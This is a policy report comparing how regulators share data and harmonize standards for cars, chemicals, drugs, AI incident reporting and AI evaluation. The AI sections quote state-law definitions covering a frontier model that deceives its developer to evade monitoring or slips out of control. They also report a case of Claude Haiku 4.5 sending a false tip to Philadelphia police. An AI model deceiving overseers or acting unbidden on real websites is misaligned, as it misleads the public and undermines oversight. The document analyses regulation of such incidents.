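The study also did not show that the cars were equivalent. In *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles*, Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2018) tested whether the difference in risk was within two percentage points in either direction, a tolerance they chose arbitrarily as an illustration. For crashes in the United States, the chance that the true difference fell within that range was 59 percent for front and side impacts and 17 percent for rollovers.

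The rules may not be the reason for the differences. Consumer ratings also influence car design, buyers on one continent may choose safer models, and Americans drive many more SUVs and pickup trucks. In front and side crashes, the European advantage was also especially large for people not wearing seat belts, even though American rules require a test with unbelted dummies, which would be expected to make American cars relatively good at protecting them.

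The 2015 report analyzed mirrors and headlamps separately. Lane-change crashes on the driver's side, relative to those on the passenger's side, were 24 percent more common in the United States than in Portugal and the United Kingdom, the two European countries with usable data. This is consistent with curved mirrors working better, although passing habits may differ too. For headlamps, the report used the switch to or from daylight saving time, when the same hour of the day suddenly becomes lighter or darker. The added danger to pedestrians in the dark was about a third lower in the United States, perhaps because American headlamps light them up better, but the estimate's uncertainty range included no difference. The analysis also left out glare.

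Incompatible records were a large part of why it was hard to learn from the differences between the safety rules. One database counted 3 centimeters of crushed passenger space as minor intrusion, while others started at 6, and the French one recorded percentages. Investigators used two methods to work out the change in speed, so the team had to derive a formula to convert one into the other. Data agreements prevented the European institutes from sharing their raw records, so the team scored 193,563 candidate models for front and side crashes to find the one that fit best. Flannagan and colleagues warn that harmonizing the records added uncertainty they could not measure.

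### Costs to buyers and harm to people

Flannagan and colleagues note that testing a model under both systems and adapting its design to each can be expensive, but they give no figure. Much of the cost doesn't depend on how many cars the company sells, so it matters most for models with small sales. Suppose, for illustration, that adapting a model costs $50 million. Spread over 500,000 cars, that is $100 each, but over 5,000 cars it is $10,000 each, and the company would probably not export the model. Buyers therefore face both higher prices and a smaller choice of cars. If the duplicate work ended, carmakers might keep the savings, as the southern railroads did.

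If flat mirrors cause crashes, the problem is the American rule that requires them. American regulators can change that rule without asking Europe, and the harm would remain if every country adopted it. A single worldwide standard might have required flat mirrors everywhere, leaving no curved ones on the road for comparison. It is also unclear which existing set of rules a single standard should copy, since one seems to protect people better in front and side crashes and the other in rollovers.

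So far, each side has mostly borne the consequences of its own choices, because an American company must normally meet European rules to sell cars in Europe. Mutual recognition would change that, and the EU and the United States said in a joint statement in August 2025 that they intended to recognize each other's car standards. One of ETSC's main objections is that European pedestrians could then face more cars whose makers never had to consider pedestrian safety. ETSC also cites the study's finding that European cars were 33 percent safer in front and side crashes. That figure is about right for crashes in the United States, but the advantage was 20 percent for crashes in Europe, and the 33 percent figure leaves out rollovers, in which European cars did worse.

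Regulators could instead recognize rules one at a time. According to ETSC's *Briefing* on the earlier trade talks, the European Commission studied seat-belt anchorages, lighting and mirrors, and found that only some of the American and European rules were equivalent. Accepting the equivalent ones would avoid some duplicate tests without exposing anyone to a weaker rule, but comparing each pair of rules would take a lot of work.

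### What has to cross, and how fast

Having two sets of car rules probably costs buyers money, so the claim that they coexist without harm is too strong. But American and European cars can use the same roads, and buyers don't need imported cars immediately. If a company takes two years to adapt a model, the delay costs money and customers wait or buy something else. Electricity is different because power companies have to generate it at almost the same moment as people use it. In 2011 they could not store nearly enough to cover Tokyo's shortage on March 14, and power arriving in April would have been too late.

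A converter used in an emergency therefore needs enough capacity as well as speed. Fire crews with the right hose adapter get all the water they need, but Japan's converters worked as designed and could carry only a tenth of the missing power. Likewise, a system that can translate ten AI incident reports a month may not be able to handle a thousand in a week.

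## Chemical tests and drug reports shared by regulators who decide separately

Carmakers often have to test the same model under both American and European rules, and the researchers who compared the two sets of cars had to convert crash records that didn't match. Regulators of chemicals and medicines have avoided much of this trouble by agreeing on how companies should test a product and how to record its side effects. Each regulator still decides for itself whether to allow the product.

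### Accepting the data but not the conclusion

If a German company has tested whether a new pesticide kills fish, and Japan requires a slightly different test, the company has to pay for a second study to sell the pesticide there, even though the result will probably be much the same. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, set up a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data to prevent this. Its *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) obliges each member to accept safety data from any other member if the tests meet two conditions.

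The company must use a method from the OECD's test guidelines, and the laboratory must follow the principles of good laboratory practice. There are now more than 160 guidelines for measuring such things as a chemical's effects on human health, how quickly it breaks down in the environment, and how much pesticide remains on food. Good laboratory practice covers how a laboratory runs any study. Staff must write a plan in advance, record any departure from it and keep the raw data. A study director takes responsibility for the whole study, and quality assurance staff who are not involved in it check that everyone followed the rules. Both conditions are necessary because the results can be unreliable if either the method or the laboratory's work is poor.

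In 1989 the OECD added inspections. According to the Government of Canada, each country must inspect its laboratories and audit their studies, and the duty to accept data covers only countries that have an authority to carry out these checks.

The receiving country must accept the study, but it decides how to interpret the results and which tests to require. Japan could judge the results of the German fish study more strictly than Germany does, perhaps because Japanese farmers would spray the pesticide on flooded rice fields, and it could refuse to approve the product. Countries have good reasons to disagree about how much harm to fish is acceptable, but few to disagree about how long the test should last.

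### What shared tests save

The OECD estimates that its chemical safety program produces a net saving of about €309 million a year. *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* explains the calculation, which uses April 2018 surveys of governments and companies. From the companies' answers, the OECD estimated that if each country had developed its own test methods, a second country would reject 35 percent of the test data for pesticides and for biocides, such as disinfectants, and 30 percent for industrial chemicals.

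Pesticides account for most of the total. About 11 new ones reach the market each year, and testing each costs about €21.5 million, or €236.5 million a year. Companies sell each one in an average of 3.5 regions, or 2.5 beyond the first. Without shared methods, they would have to repeat 35 percent of the testing in each additional region, which would cost 2.5 × 0.35 × €236.5 million, or about €207 million a year.

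| Source of saving | € million per year |
|---|---|
| Pesticide tests not repeated | 206.9 |
| Biocide tests not repeated | 61.3 |
| Tests of new industrial chemicals avoided | 44.7 |
| Tests of existing industrial chemicals avoided | 0.8 |
| Common format for governments' pesticide reviews | 2.2 |
| Common format for companies' pesticide applications | 2.0 |
| Cost of running the program | −8.4 |
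| Net saving | 309.5 |

The 35 percent is the weakest number in the calculation, because it comes from companies that benefit from the system and have never operated without it. The OECD considers it conservative, since it implies that countries would still accept 65 percent of data produced by methods other than their own. If the true figure were 10 percent, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €59 million, which is still seven times the cost of the whole program. The OECD's previous estimate, from 2006–08 data, was €177 million. Much of the increase comes from counting biocides for the first time and assuming that companies sell pesticides in 3.5 regions instead of 3.

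Common formats produce only about 1 percent of the savings. Testing a pesticide costs some 90 times as much as preparing the application, so most of the savings come from agreeing on test methods. Nearly all of the savings go to companies, and whether they pass any on to customers depends on competition, as it did with the southern railroads. But the OECD also estimates that accepting one another's data spares about 22,800 laboratory animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone.

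### One side effect in two databases

Medicines have a similar arrangement. In 1990 regulators and drug industry associations from Europe, the United States and Japan founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes guidelines for testing, manufacturing and monitoring drugs. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, point out that a company may have to run additional human trials and animal studies when countries demand different data.

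The ICH created a common format for drug applications, the Common Technical Document. Four of its five parts are arranged the same way everywhere, and they cover summaries, manufacturing quality, animal and laboratory studies, and human trials. The fifth holds forms and proposed labels specific to each region. A company can therefore assemble most of an application once and submit it to both the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose recommendations the European Commission normally follows.

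A common format matters more after a drug goes on sale, because a rare side effect may become visible only when regulators combine cases from many countries. They also need to avoid counting the same case twice, which could make a side effect look more common than it is. Two ICH standards help. E2B specifies the fields of an electronic report on a suspected side effect, and MedDRA provides standard medical terms for some of those fields.

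Suppose a patient's liver fails soon after she starts a new drug, and her doctor in Lyon tells the manufacturer. EMA's *ICH guideline E2B (R3) on electronic transmission of individual case safety reports* requires a valid report to include at least an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a reaction and a suspect drug. Her age or sex is enough to identify her for this purpose. The manufacturer gives the case a number that combines the country, the company and its own report number, such as FR-companyname-12345.

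The manufacturer then sends the report to the EU's database, EudraVigilance, and to the FDA's, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. It also sends a copy to an American partner that sells the drug, and the partner forwards it to the FDA, which now has two reports about one patient. When a report is forwarded, some of its fields have to stay the same and others have to change.

| Field | What it contains | When someone forwards the report |
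|---|---|---|
| Worldwide unique case identification number | The number from the first electronic report | Must not change |
| First sender of this case | Whether a regulator or someone else created that report | Must not change |
| Sender's safety report identifier | The current sender's own number | Changes |
| Other case identifiers | Numbers that earlier senders used | Forwarder adds the previous sender's number |
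| Date of creation | When the sender created this version | Changes |
| Local criteria for an expedited report | Whether the case is urgent under the sender's local rules | May change |

The FDA can tell that the two reports describe one case because both have the same worldwide number. European and American staff can also tell that they are discussing the same patient, because the case has that number in EudraVigilance too. If she later dies, the manufacturer sends an update with the same worldwide number and a new creation date, so each regulator can recognize it as a later version instead of a second case. Whoever forwards a report may not change or leave out medical information unless they have learned something new.

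The databases must also record her reaction in the same way. The doctor described it in French, and the manufacturer chooses the closest match among MedDRA's most detailed entries, called lowest level terms. Each term has the same code in every language, so an American analyst searching for liver failure will find the case. Two coders may choose slightly different terms for the same illness, but MedDRA groups near-synonyms under broader headings. *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the vocabulary is available in 27 languages and that more than 16,000 people in 108 countries have been trained to use it.

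The system is less reliable when a case enters it twice. If the doctor also tells the French authorities, they may create their own electronic report with a different worldwide number. Someone then has to recognize the duplicate from the patient's age and sex, the drug and the dates, because her initials may have been removed to comply with privacy law. Regulators exchanging AI incident reports would face the same problem whenever a company and one of its customers both reported a failure.

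E2B leaves each authority free to decide which cases are urgent. The EU requires reports of all serious reactions within 15 days, while the FDA's 15-day rule covers only serious reactions that the drug's label doesn't already mention. The field for local urgency records the sender's answer, and the guideline includes a warning to authorities in other countries that this answer may not apply to them. Regions can also add their own fields, according to ECA Academy's *FDA´s Implementation Guide for ICH E2B (R3)*.

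### How often the regulators agree

Kashoki and colleagues, who worked at the EMA and the FDA, compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 new drug applications between 2014 and 2016. The agencies reached the same initial decision 91 percent of the time, and 98 percent after companies had resubmitted applications or the agencies had re-examined them. Brennan (2019) reports in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* that the FDA at first declined eight drugs that the EMA approved, and the EMA declined one that the FDA approved. In the end, they disagreed on only two drugs, the fertility drug corifollitropin alfa and the muscular dystrophy treatment ataluren, both of which the EMA had approved and the FDA had not.

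Much of this agreement could occur without shared standards. Companies rarely apply unless they expect to succeed, so two agencies would often both approve a drug. If each approved 90 percent of applications at random, they would reach the same decision 82 percent of the time. The study also has no comparison with the years before the ICH, so it cannot show how much of the agreement comes from shared standards. Paquet notes that it covered a short period and left out important categories of biologics, which are medicines made from living cells or organisms.

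According to the EMA, the agencies disagreed most often because they reached different conclusions about whether a drug worked, and next most often because they had received different clinical data. Companies more often applied to the FDA first, so the EMA often saw additional trials or longer follow-up of the same patients. When the FDA approved a drug on the second attempt, it was usually because the company had submitted data that the EMA had already seen. Much of the early disagreement therefore came from different evidence, and an agreement to share evidence could remove that difference.

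Common rules for running trials and a common dossier format do not ensure that a company sends every agency the same studies and results. RAPS describes another comparison, of 20 applications submitted to both agencies. Only 4 of the 20 trials that both agencies received had the same clinical evidence, and 13 differed even in the number of patients.

Regulators also disagree when they have the same evidence. The FDA approved glutamine for sickle cell disease because patients taking it in a trial had fewer hospital visits for painful crises than those on a placebo. The EMA's experts decided that the main study had not shown this. European regulators recommended approving melflufen, a cancer drug, even after its maker had stopped selling it in the United States because of FDA concerns. Pink Sheet's *Oncopeptides’ Melflufen* attributes the split to different readings of the same trial. *FDA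 first to global follow-on* examined cancer drugs that the FDA had approved through faster procedures, and found that 19 of 28 later EMA approvals relied on the same main trials as the FDA's but differed in some part of the analysis.

A second review can catch what the first one missed. Mulinari and Davis, whose research is described by RAPS, found that FDA reviewers understood the evidence on the flu drug Relenza better than their European counterparts did. The manufacturer wanted to pool results from different trials, but the FDA's staff refused and approved more cautious claims on the label. If Europe's review had also been binding in the United States, American doctors would have read the more optimistic European label.

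Separate decisions also have drawbacks. Two agencies duplicate much of each other's work, and patients in one place may wait for a drug that is already on sale in the other. Disagreement may be growing for some medicines. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) reports a widening gap between the United States and the EU on orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases. However, part of this gap is medicines that both sides have approved but only the United States classes as orphan drugs, a status that brings financial incentives. In those cases the two sides disagree about which drugs to subsidize, but patients in both places can still get them.

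### Who writes the methods and how they change

Shared methods can go out of date because many countries have to agree to change them. The OECD has revised its principles of good laboratory practice only once, in 1997. It amended its test guidelines just once between March 1989 and July 1995, but has since changed them almost every year. In 2016, for example, it adopted 4 new guidelines, updated 10, corrected 10 and deleted 1. In 2018 the OECD's governing council allowed its chemicals committee to make such changes without its approval. Because each guideline covers one test, experts can rewrite one without reopening the other 160. Even yearly revisions might be too slow for AI evaluation protocols, though.

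E2B is harder to revise in pieces, because everyone who sends or receives reports has to update their software. EMA's *Implementing ISO ICSR/ICH E2B(R3)* dates the adoption of the current guide to November 2012. The EU made the new format compulsory in June 2022, and the FDA did so only on October 1, 2026, under *E2B(R3) Data Standards; Regional Data Elements and Implementation Schedule*. So most of the delay came after the experts had finished writing. In the meantime, people had to convert reports between the old and new versions. The field for local urgency was optional in the old version and is compulsory in the new one, so the guideline has to permit a "no information" code for old reports in which that field is blank.

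Another worry is that companies, which help write the standards, might favor methods that overlook harms they would rather not find. Drug industry associations founded the ICH together with regulators, and an industry federation held the MedDRA trademark on the ICH's behalf. The usual defense of industry's role is that companies know which tests are practical, and that only regulators vote on the final adoption of an ICH guideline. Regulators can also reject a company's interpretation, as the FDA did with Relenza.

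That safeguard works only for data that somebody has collected. If a shared test does not check for a kind of harm, every country that relies on it will miss that harm, much as banks in many countries bought the same mortgage securities under the Basel rules. A country can still demand an additional test, since the OECD leaves data requirements to national authorities. But if no OECD guideline covers the test, other countries have no duty to accept the results, and the company may have to pay to repeat the work elsewhere.

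Countries outside the founding group had little say in the early standards. The ICH had 16 members in November 2018, according to Pink Sheet's *ICH Wraps Up Organizational Changes To Deliver On Global Initiative Promise* (2018), and 25 by June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). Nigeria and South Africa joined only in November 2025. SBE News (2025) reports that a national regulator must apply three ICH guidelines before it can become a member. These cover how long drugs stay stable, how factories make active ingredients, and how researchers conduct clinical trials. New members can influence later guidelines, but they have to accept these three as written.

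In return, they get evidence that they could not afford to produce. Six countries outside the OECD (Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa) participate fully in Mutual Acceptance of Data, so other participants must also accept tests from their laboratories. The common format for pesticide reviews helps small agencies too. Reviewing a new pesticide takes a government about 1.95 person-years, and officials told the OECD that starting from another country's review saves about 1.02 person-years.

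Such a country remains free to reject a pesticide that richer countries allow, but to decide well it needs people who can judge whether the foreign review applies to local crops, rivers and working conditions. An agency with only a few toxicologists may end up adopting the other country's conclusion along with its data.

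## AI incident reports

AI regulators have only begun to collect reports, and they have no equivalent of the case number that drug regulators use to recognize two reports about the same patient. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws requiring companies to report the most serious failures of frontier models. The laws define these failures the same way but set different deadlines and name different offices to receive the reports. The EU's main reporting rule covers different products and kinds of harm. The OECD and ETSI, a European standards organization, have each proposed a common form that would record far more than the states require, but neither has a field for a case number.

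### What companies must report

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this leads to death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
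- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior do not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

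The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat this definition almost word for word. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most of the Illinois law takes effect on the same date, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

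The EU AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident", which means a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, must report these incidents (Article 73, reprinted in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1*, 2026). The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

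| | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident |
| New York | Frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Illinois | Frontier developer | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
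| EU, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

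Article 73 covers high-risk systems, while the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers the most capable general-purpose models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign promise to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The theft of a model's weights counts as a breach even if nobody gets hurt. The three states generally don't require companies to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, but by the time someone is hurt, it may be too late to do much about it.

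The deadlines also start at different moments. Suppose engineers find logs on May 1 that give them good reason to believe an incident has occurred, and an investigation confirms it on May 10. New York and Illinois must have the report by May 4. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, a term the California Legislature did not define. The California report is due on May 16 if discovering means finding the logs, but if it means confirming the incident, the report is due on May 25, three weeks after the New York and Illinois deadline.

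Each state's form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. None of the laws requires a separate field for the model's name, the place or the number of people hurt. A developer would probably mention these details in its statement, but officials could not sort reports by them without reading each one.

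New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for each later one, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face these penalties if they fail to do so.

None of the three states accepts a report made to another state. Each can instead accept compliance with a federal rule that is substantially equivalent or stricter. New York would still ask for a copy of the report, and Illinois would also require the federal rule to include independent audits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the federal draft of June 2026 would give companies 15 days to report an incident and would override state laws on model development. New York might well decide that 15 days is not equivalent to its own 72 hours.

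### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to coverage including Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed several cases, including this one, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

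None of these laws would have required a report. California's was the only state law in force at the time. Nobody was hurt, so the incident could only have met California's definition under the part about deception, which covers a model that deceives its own developer. This tip could have misled the police rather than the developer, and it showed no obvious increase in catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so a report would not be required in 2027 either. The model may also have used too little computation to count as a frontier model, since Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models.

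Article 73 applies only to incidents in EU countries. Even if Claude had sent the tip to the police in Lyon, a message that ended up as spam would not have done serious harm, and Claude was probably not acting as a high-risk system. The code of practice also covers only incidents that involve serious harm or a serious security breach.

The result would be different if officers had believed the tip and injured an innocent person during an arrest. Suppose all three state laws were in force and the model was large enough to be covered. Lawyers would have to decide whether there had been a "loss of control", which none of the laws defines. If there had, Anthropic would have to send separate reports to California within 15 days and to New York and two Illinois agencies within 72 hours. None of the states limits the duty to incidents within its borders. So four offices would learn about an injury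 in Pennsylvania, but the laws would not require Anthropic to tell anyone in Pennsylvania unless people were still in imminent danger.

No reporting deadline would have made Anthropic notice the tip sooner, because they all start only once the company knows or suspects something. The police complained about detection as well as reporting, and a faster reporting rule would fix only the reporting.

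A law about catastrophes can reasonably exclude a tip that ended up as spam. But the same behavior on another website could do real damage, and other companies might want to know about it. The OECD's proposed form has a place to report such cases.

### The OECD's 29 fields

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) propose 29 fields for incident reports, seven of them mandatory. They started with 88 possible fields from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its product recalls portal, its AI Incidents Monitor (which collects cases from news reports) and the AI Incident Database (a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative). They kept the 10 fields that appeared in at least three sources, then added 19 to cover important details the 10 had missed.

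| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Basic facts | **Title**; **description**; **how the AI system is related to the incident**; **who is reporting**; date; country; **supporting material**; name and version of the system; developer or deployer |
| Harm | **Severity**; **type of harm**; amount of harm; whether someone used the system in an unintended or wrongful way |
| People and planet | Who was affected; effects on human rights; which of the OECD's AI principles were involved |
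| Economic context | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; how widely the system was in use |
| Data | Link to the training data |
| Model | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction between several AI systems |
| Task | What the system was doing; how autonomous it was |
| Other | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; additional information |

For several fields, the person reporting chooses from a list. They can describe the system as a "direct cause" or a "contributing factor", for example, and rate the severity from "hazard" to "disaster". A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so. Anyone can submit the form, so either Anthropic or the Philadelphia police could have reported the Philadelphia tip as a hazard with Claude as the direct cause. They would still have had to choose a type of harm, because that field is mandatory even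 when no harm has occurred.

The date, the country and the name of the AI system are all optional. This makes sense for a form open to the public, because someone harmed by a chatbot may not know which version it was, but it makes little sense for companies, which do know. Perset and colleagues say that whoever runs a reporting system may make more fields mandatory. A regulator that collects reports from developers should require at least these three.

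The framework lets each country decide how to respond to a report. Unlike the OECD's system for chemical tests, it does not require countries to accept one another's data.

### ETSI's record and directory

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) turns the OECD's fields into a record that computers can exchange, which it calls a "common container". It adds a version number, bringing the total to 30 fields, and makes eight of them mandatory. The date, the country and the system's name remain optional.

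ETSI's Part 1 covers how to find the records. It specifies a directory entry with five mandatory fields: the version of the format, the type of resource, its name, its address and a contact. Two optional fields cover access restrictions and other information. The entry describes a source of information about incidents, such as a database or a technical specification, rather than any particular incident. A French regulator could publish an entry for its database, marked as open only to other regulators, and a Japanese regulator could find it and ask for access. One directory can also list another, so nobody has to run a central one.

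ETSI chose this design because it found three groups with different needs. Independent collectors gather reports from the public, governments run official databases, and companies deal with weaknesses in their own products. ETSI also found a basic split between safety and security, and has planned a separate container for security in Part 3. Each group can keep its own kind of record and still list it in the shared directory. But listing records in one directory does not make them comparable. If the French database used its own fields, the Japanese regulator would still need a converter to compare the French cases with its own.

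ETSI introduced differences even when copying from the OECD's form. Its list of severity levels leaves out "disaster" and includes "incident" twice. Its list of tasks leaves out "content generation", which is much of what chatbots do. It replaced the OECD's option for the number of people affected with the single word "quantification". The machine-readable version has missing commas and incomplete web addresses, so software could not load it as printed. These mistakes are easy to fix, but for now a program could not reliably convert every part of a report from one format to the other.

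ETSI has adopted the OECD's fields. The OECD planned to use them in its AI Incidents Monitor and encouraged national authorities to test them. According to ETSI, the European Commission has a "substantial interest" in such a framework because the AI Act requires several kinds of incident report. The three American states require neither format, but their laws specify only what a form must include, so the agencies could probably add the OECD's fields without new legislation.

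### Two reports in ten places

Suppose ten authorities each receive two reports a year of the same fault, and each opens an investigation only after ten reports in one year. None of them would ever investigate, although together they receive twenty reports a year. If they combined their reports, they would reach ten in about six months.

Combining reports also makes it easier to tell a real fault from a coincidence. Suppose unrelated mishaps, occurring at random, give each of the ten authorities an average of one similar report a year. The chance that an authority gets two or more in a year is then 1 − 2/*e*, or about 26 percent, so a second report is only weak evidence of a fault. Together, the ten authorities would expect ten reports a year. The chance of twenty or more is only about 0.3 percent, so twenty would be strong evidence of a fault.

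Pooling reports works only if the authorities know which ones describe the same failure. Twenty reports could describe twenty failures, or two failures that were each reported to ten authorities. The state laws will create this problem on a small scale, because a developer has to report the same failure to California, New York and Illinois. A shared case number would solve it. ETSI defines an identifier for individual AI incidents, but neither its directory entry nor its common container has a field for one. Adding that field would probably help pooling more than most of the other 30 fields do.

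Staff also have to recognize when different reports describe the same fault. Drug regulators use a standard medical vocabulary for this, while the OECD's form mostly relies on free text to explain what went wrong with a model. Free text may be good enough now, because a language model could probably group differently worded descriptions of the same fault. That makes a standard vocabulary less important than it was when drug regulators adopted theirs. But a language model could not work out which version of a model was involved if nobody had recorded it.

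Confidentiality may be a harder problem than format. The California Legislature allows the state to share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Illinois has a similar list. Neither list mentions other states or foreign governments, so officials who wanted to pool reports with them might need clearer legal authority. The New York State Senate gave its office broader permission to send reports to "other governmental entities".

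All three states will publish yearly summaries, but these will not be much use for pooling incident data because they must be anonymous and aggregated. If each state counts one serious incident, readers may not be able to tell whether there were three incidents or one. California's summaries are due to begin in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029.

The EU goes further by requiring national authorities to notify the European Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. If the ten authorities were in ten EU countries, all twenty reports would reach the Commission. It would still need comparable reports to see the pattern, and it would not automatically learn of cases in the United States.

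### What happened with cyberattacks

Companies that suffer a cyberattack already face duplicate reporting requirements, as AI developers could later. In *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* (2023), the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force across 22 agencies, and another seven proposed. The department recommended a model definition, deadline and form, but each agency had its own legal powers and reasons for wanting reports.

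In 2022, Congress tried to make incident reporting more consistent by telling the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to write a rule requiring critical infrastructure operators to report incidents within 72 hours. CISA published a draft in 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule.

The European Commission proposed a different remedy in November 2025. Companies would report a cyber incident or data breach once, through a single entry point that would pass the information to the authorities entitled to it under each law. A shared entry point does not by itself settle what counts as an incident or when the deadline starts, so companies could still have to check several sets of rules before filing.

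Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a form before they set up AI reporting systems, because aligning the systems later would be costly and inefficient. They don't estimate the cost, but the record in cybersecurity supports their argument. The three states have an unusually good opportunity to agree on a form, because two of their laws have not taken effect and all three already share a definition.

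### What should stay different

A single definition of an incident would probably exclude events that the current definitions cover. If hiring software in Spain rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, this could be a serious incident under the AI Act, because it may breach laws protecting fundamental rights, but it falls well outside California's definition of a critical safety incident. If a frontier model still under development deceives the staff who monitor it, the American states may require a report even though nobody has been hurt, while Article 73 of the AI Act does not cover a model that is not yet on the market.

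The federal draft would use yet another definition. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it leaves out deception, a warning sign that the states' definition includes, but that, unlike most of the states' definition, it does not require actual harm. The draft could therefore cover some near-disasters that the states' definition excludes.

Countries also disagree about what counts as harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. China's rules require companies to report "illegal content" to the government, including political speech that is legal in many other countries. Few democracies would accept a common definition of harm that included such speech.

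Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and distinguished systems for learning from systems for accountability. A company will be more candid about its mistakes if the regulator receiving the report cannot fine it for them. But if nobody can be penalized, victims may get no redress and careless companies have less reason to improve. Few systems serve both purposes, so Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need more than one. The Philadelphia tip would suit a voluntary system for learning, while reporting should be mandatory for an injury caused by a frontier model.

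Confidential and public incident reports can also use the same fields, with the sensitive ones left blank in the public version. The three states exempt incident reports from public records laws, which protects trade secrets and details that attackers could use. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database let customers and researchers see what has gone wrong, but they depend on voluntary submissions and often lack the information needed to learn from a failure.

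The case for different deadlines is weaker. A short deadline gives other people an early warning, and a long one gives the company time to find out what happened. The EU provides both by allowing a company to send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. California and New York allow developers to amend their reports but do not require it. If California adopted New York's 72-hour deadline, with a fuller report to follow, it would add little work for companies that already have to meet that deadline in New York.

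Aviation shows how reports from many channels can be combined. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for groups including pilots, flight attendants and air traffic controllers. Wei and Heim also describe a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which estimated that 91 percent were reported. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports in the agency's database and added details to another 7 percent that someone else had also reported. The agency could use those details because it could tell that both reports described the same collision.

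## AI evaluation protocols

Companies and governments test AI models to find dangerous abilities before anyone is hurt, and each usually designs its own evaluation protocol, the full procedure for a test. Two laboratories can give the same model the same tasks and get different scores because they allowed it different tools or numbers of attempts. A regulator who sees only the scores can't tell whether a difference comes from the model or the test.

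### What has to match

Government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its first guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers most of the settings that can change a score.

| Setting | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Model version and host | A company that runs the model for others may use a compressed copy or limit how much text it can take in |
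| Scaffolding and tools | Scaffolding is the software that lets a model act repeatedly and use tools, such as a web browser |
| Prompt | Instructions that work well for one model may confuse another |
| Sampling settings | These control how random the model's choice of words is; the best known is called temperature |
| Attempts | Each extra attempt is another chance to succeed |
| Token budget | Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and a model that uses up its budget has to stop |
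| Safeguards | A model may refuse a task that it is able to do |
| Scoring | Two graders may disagree about the same answer |

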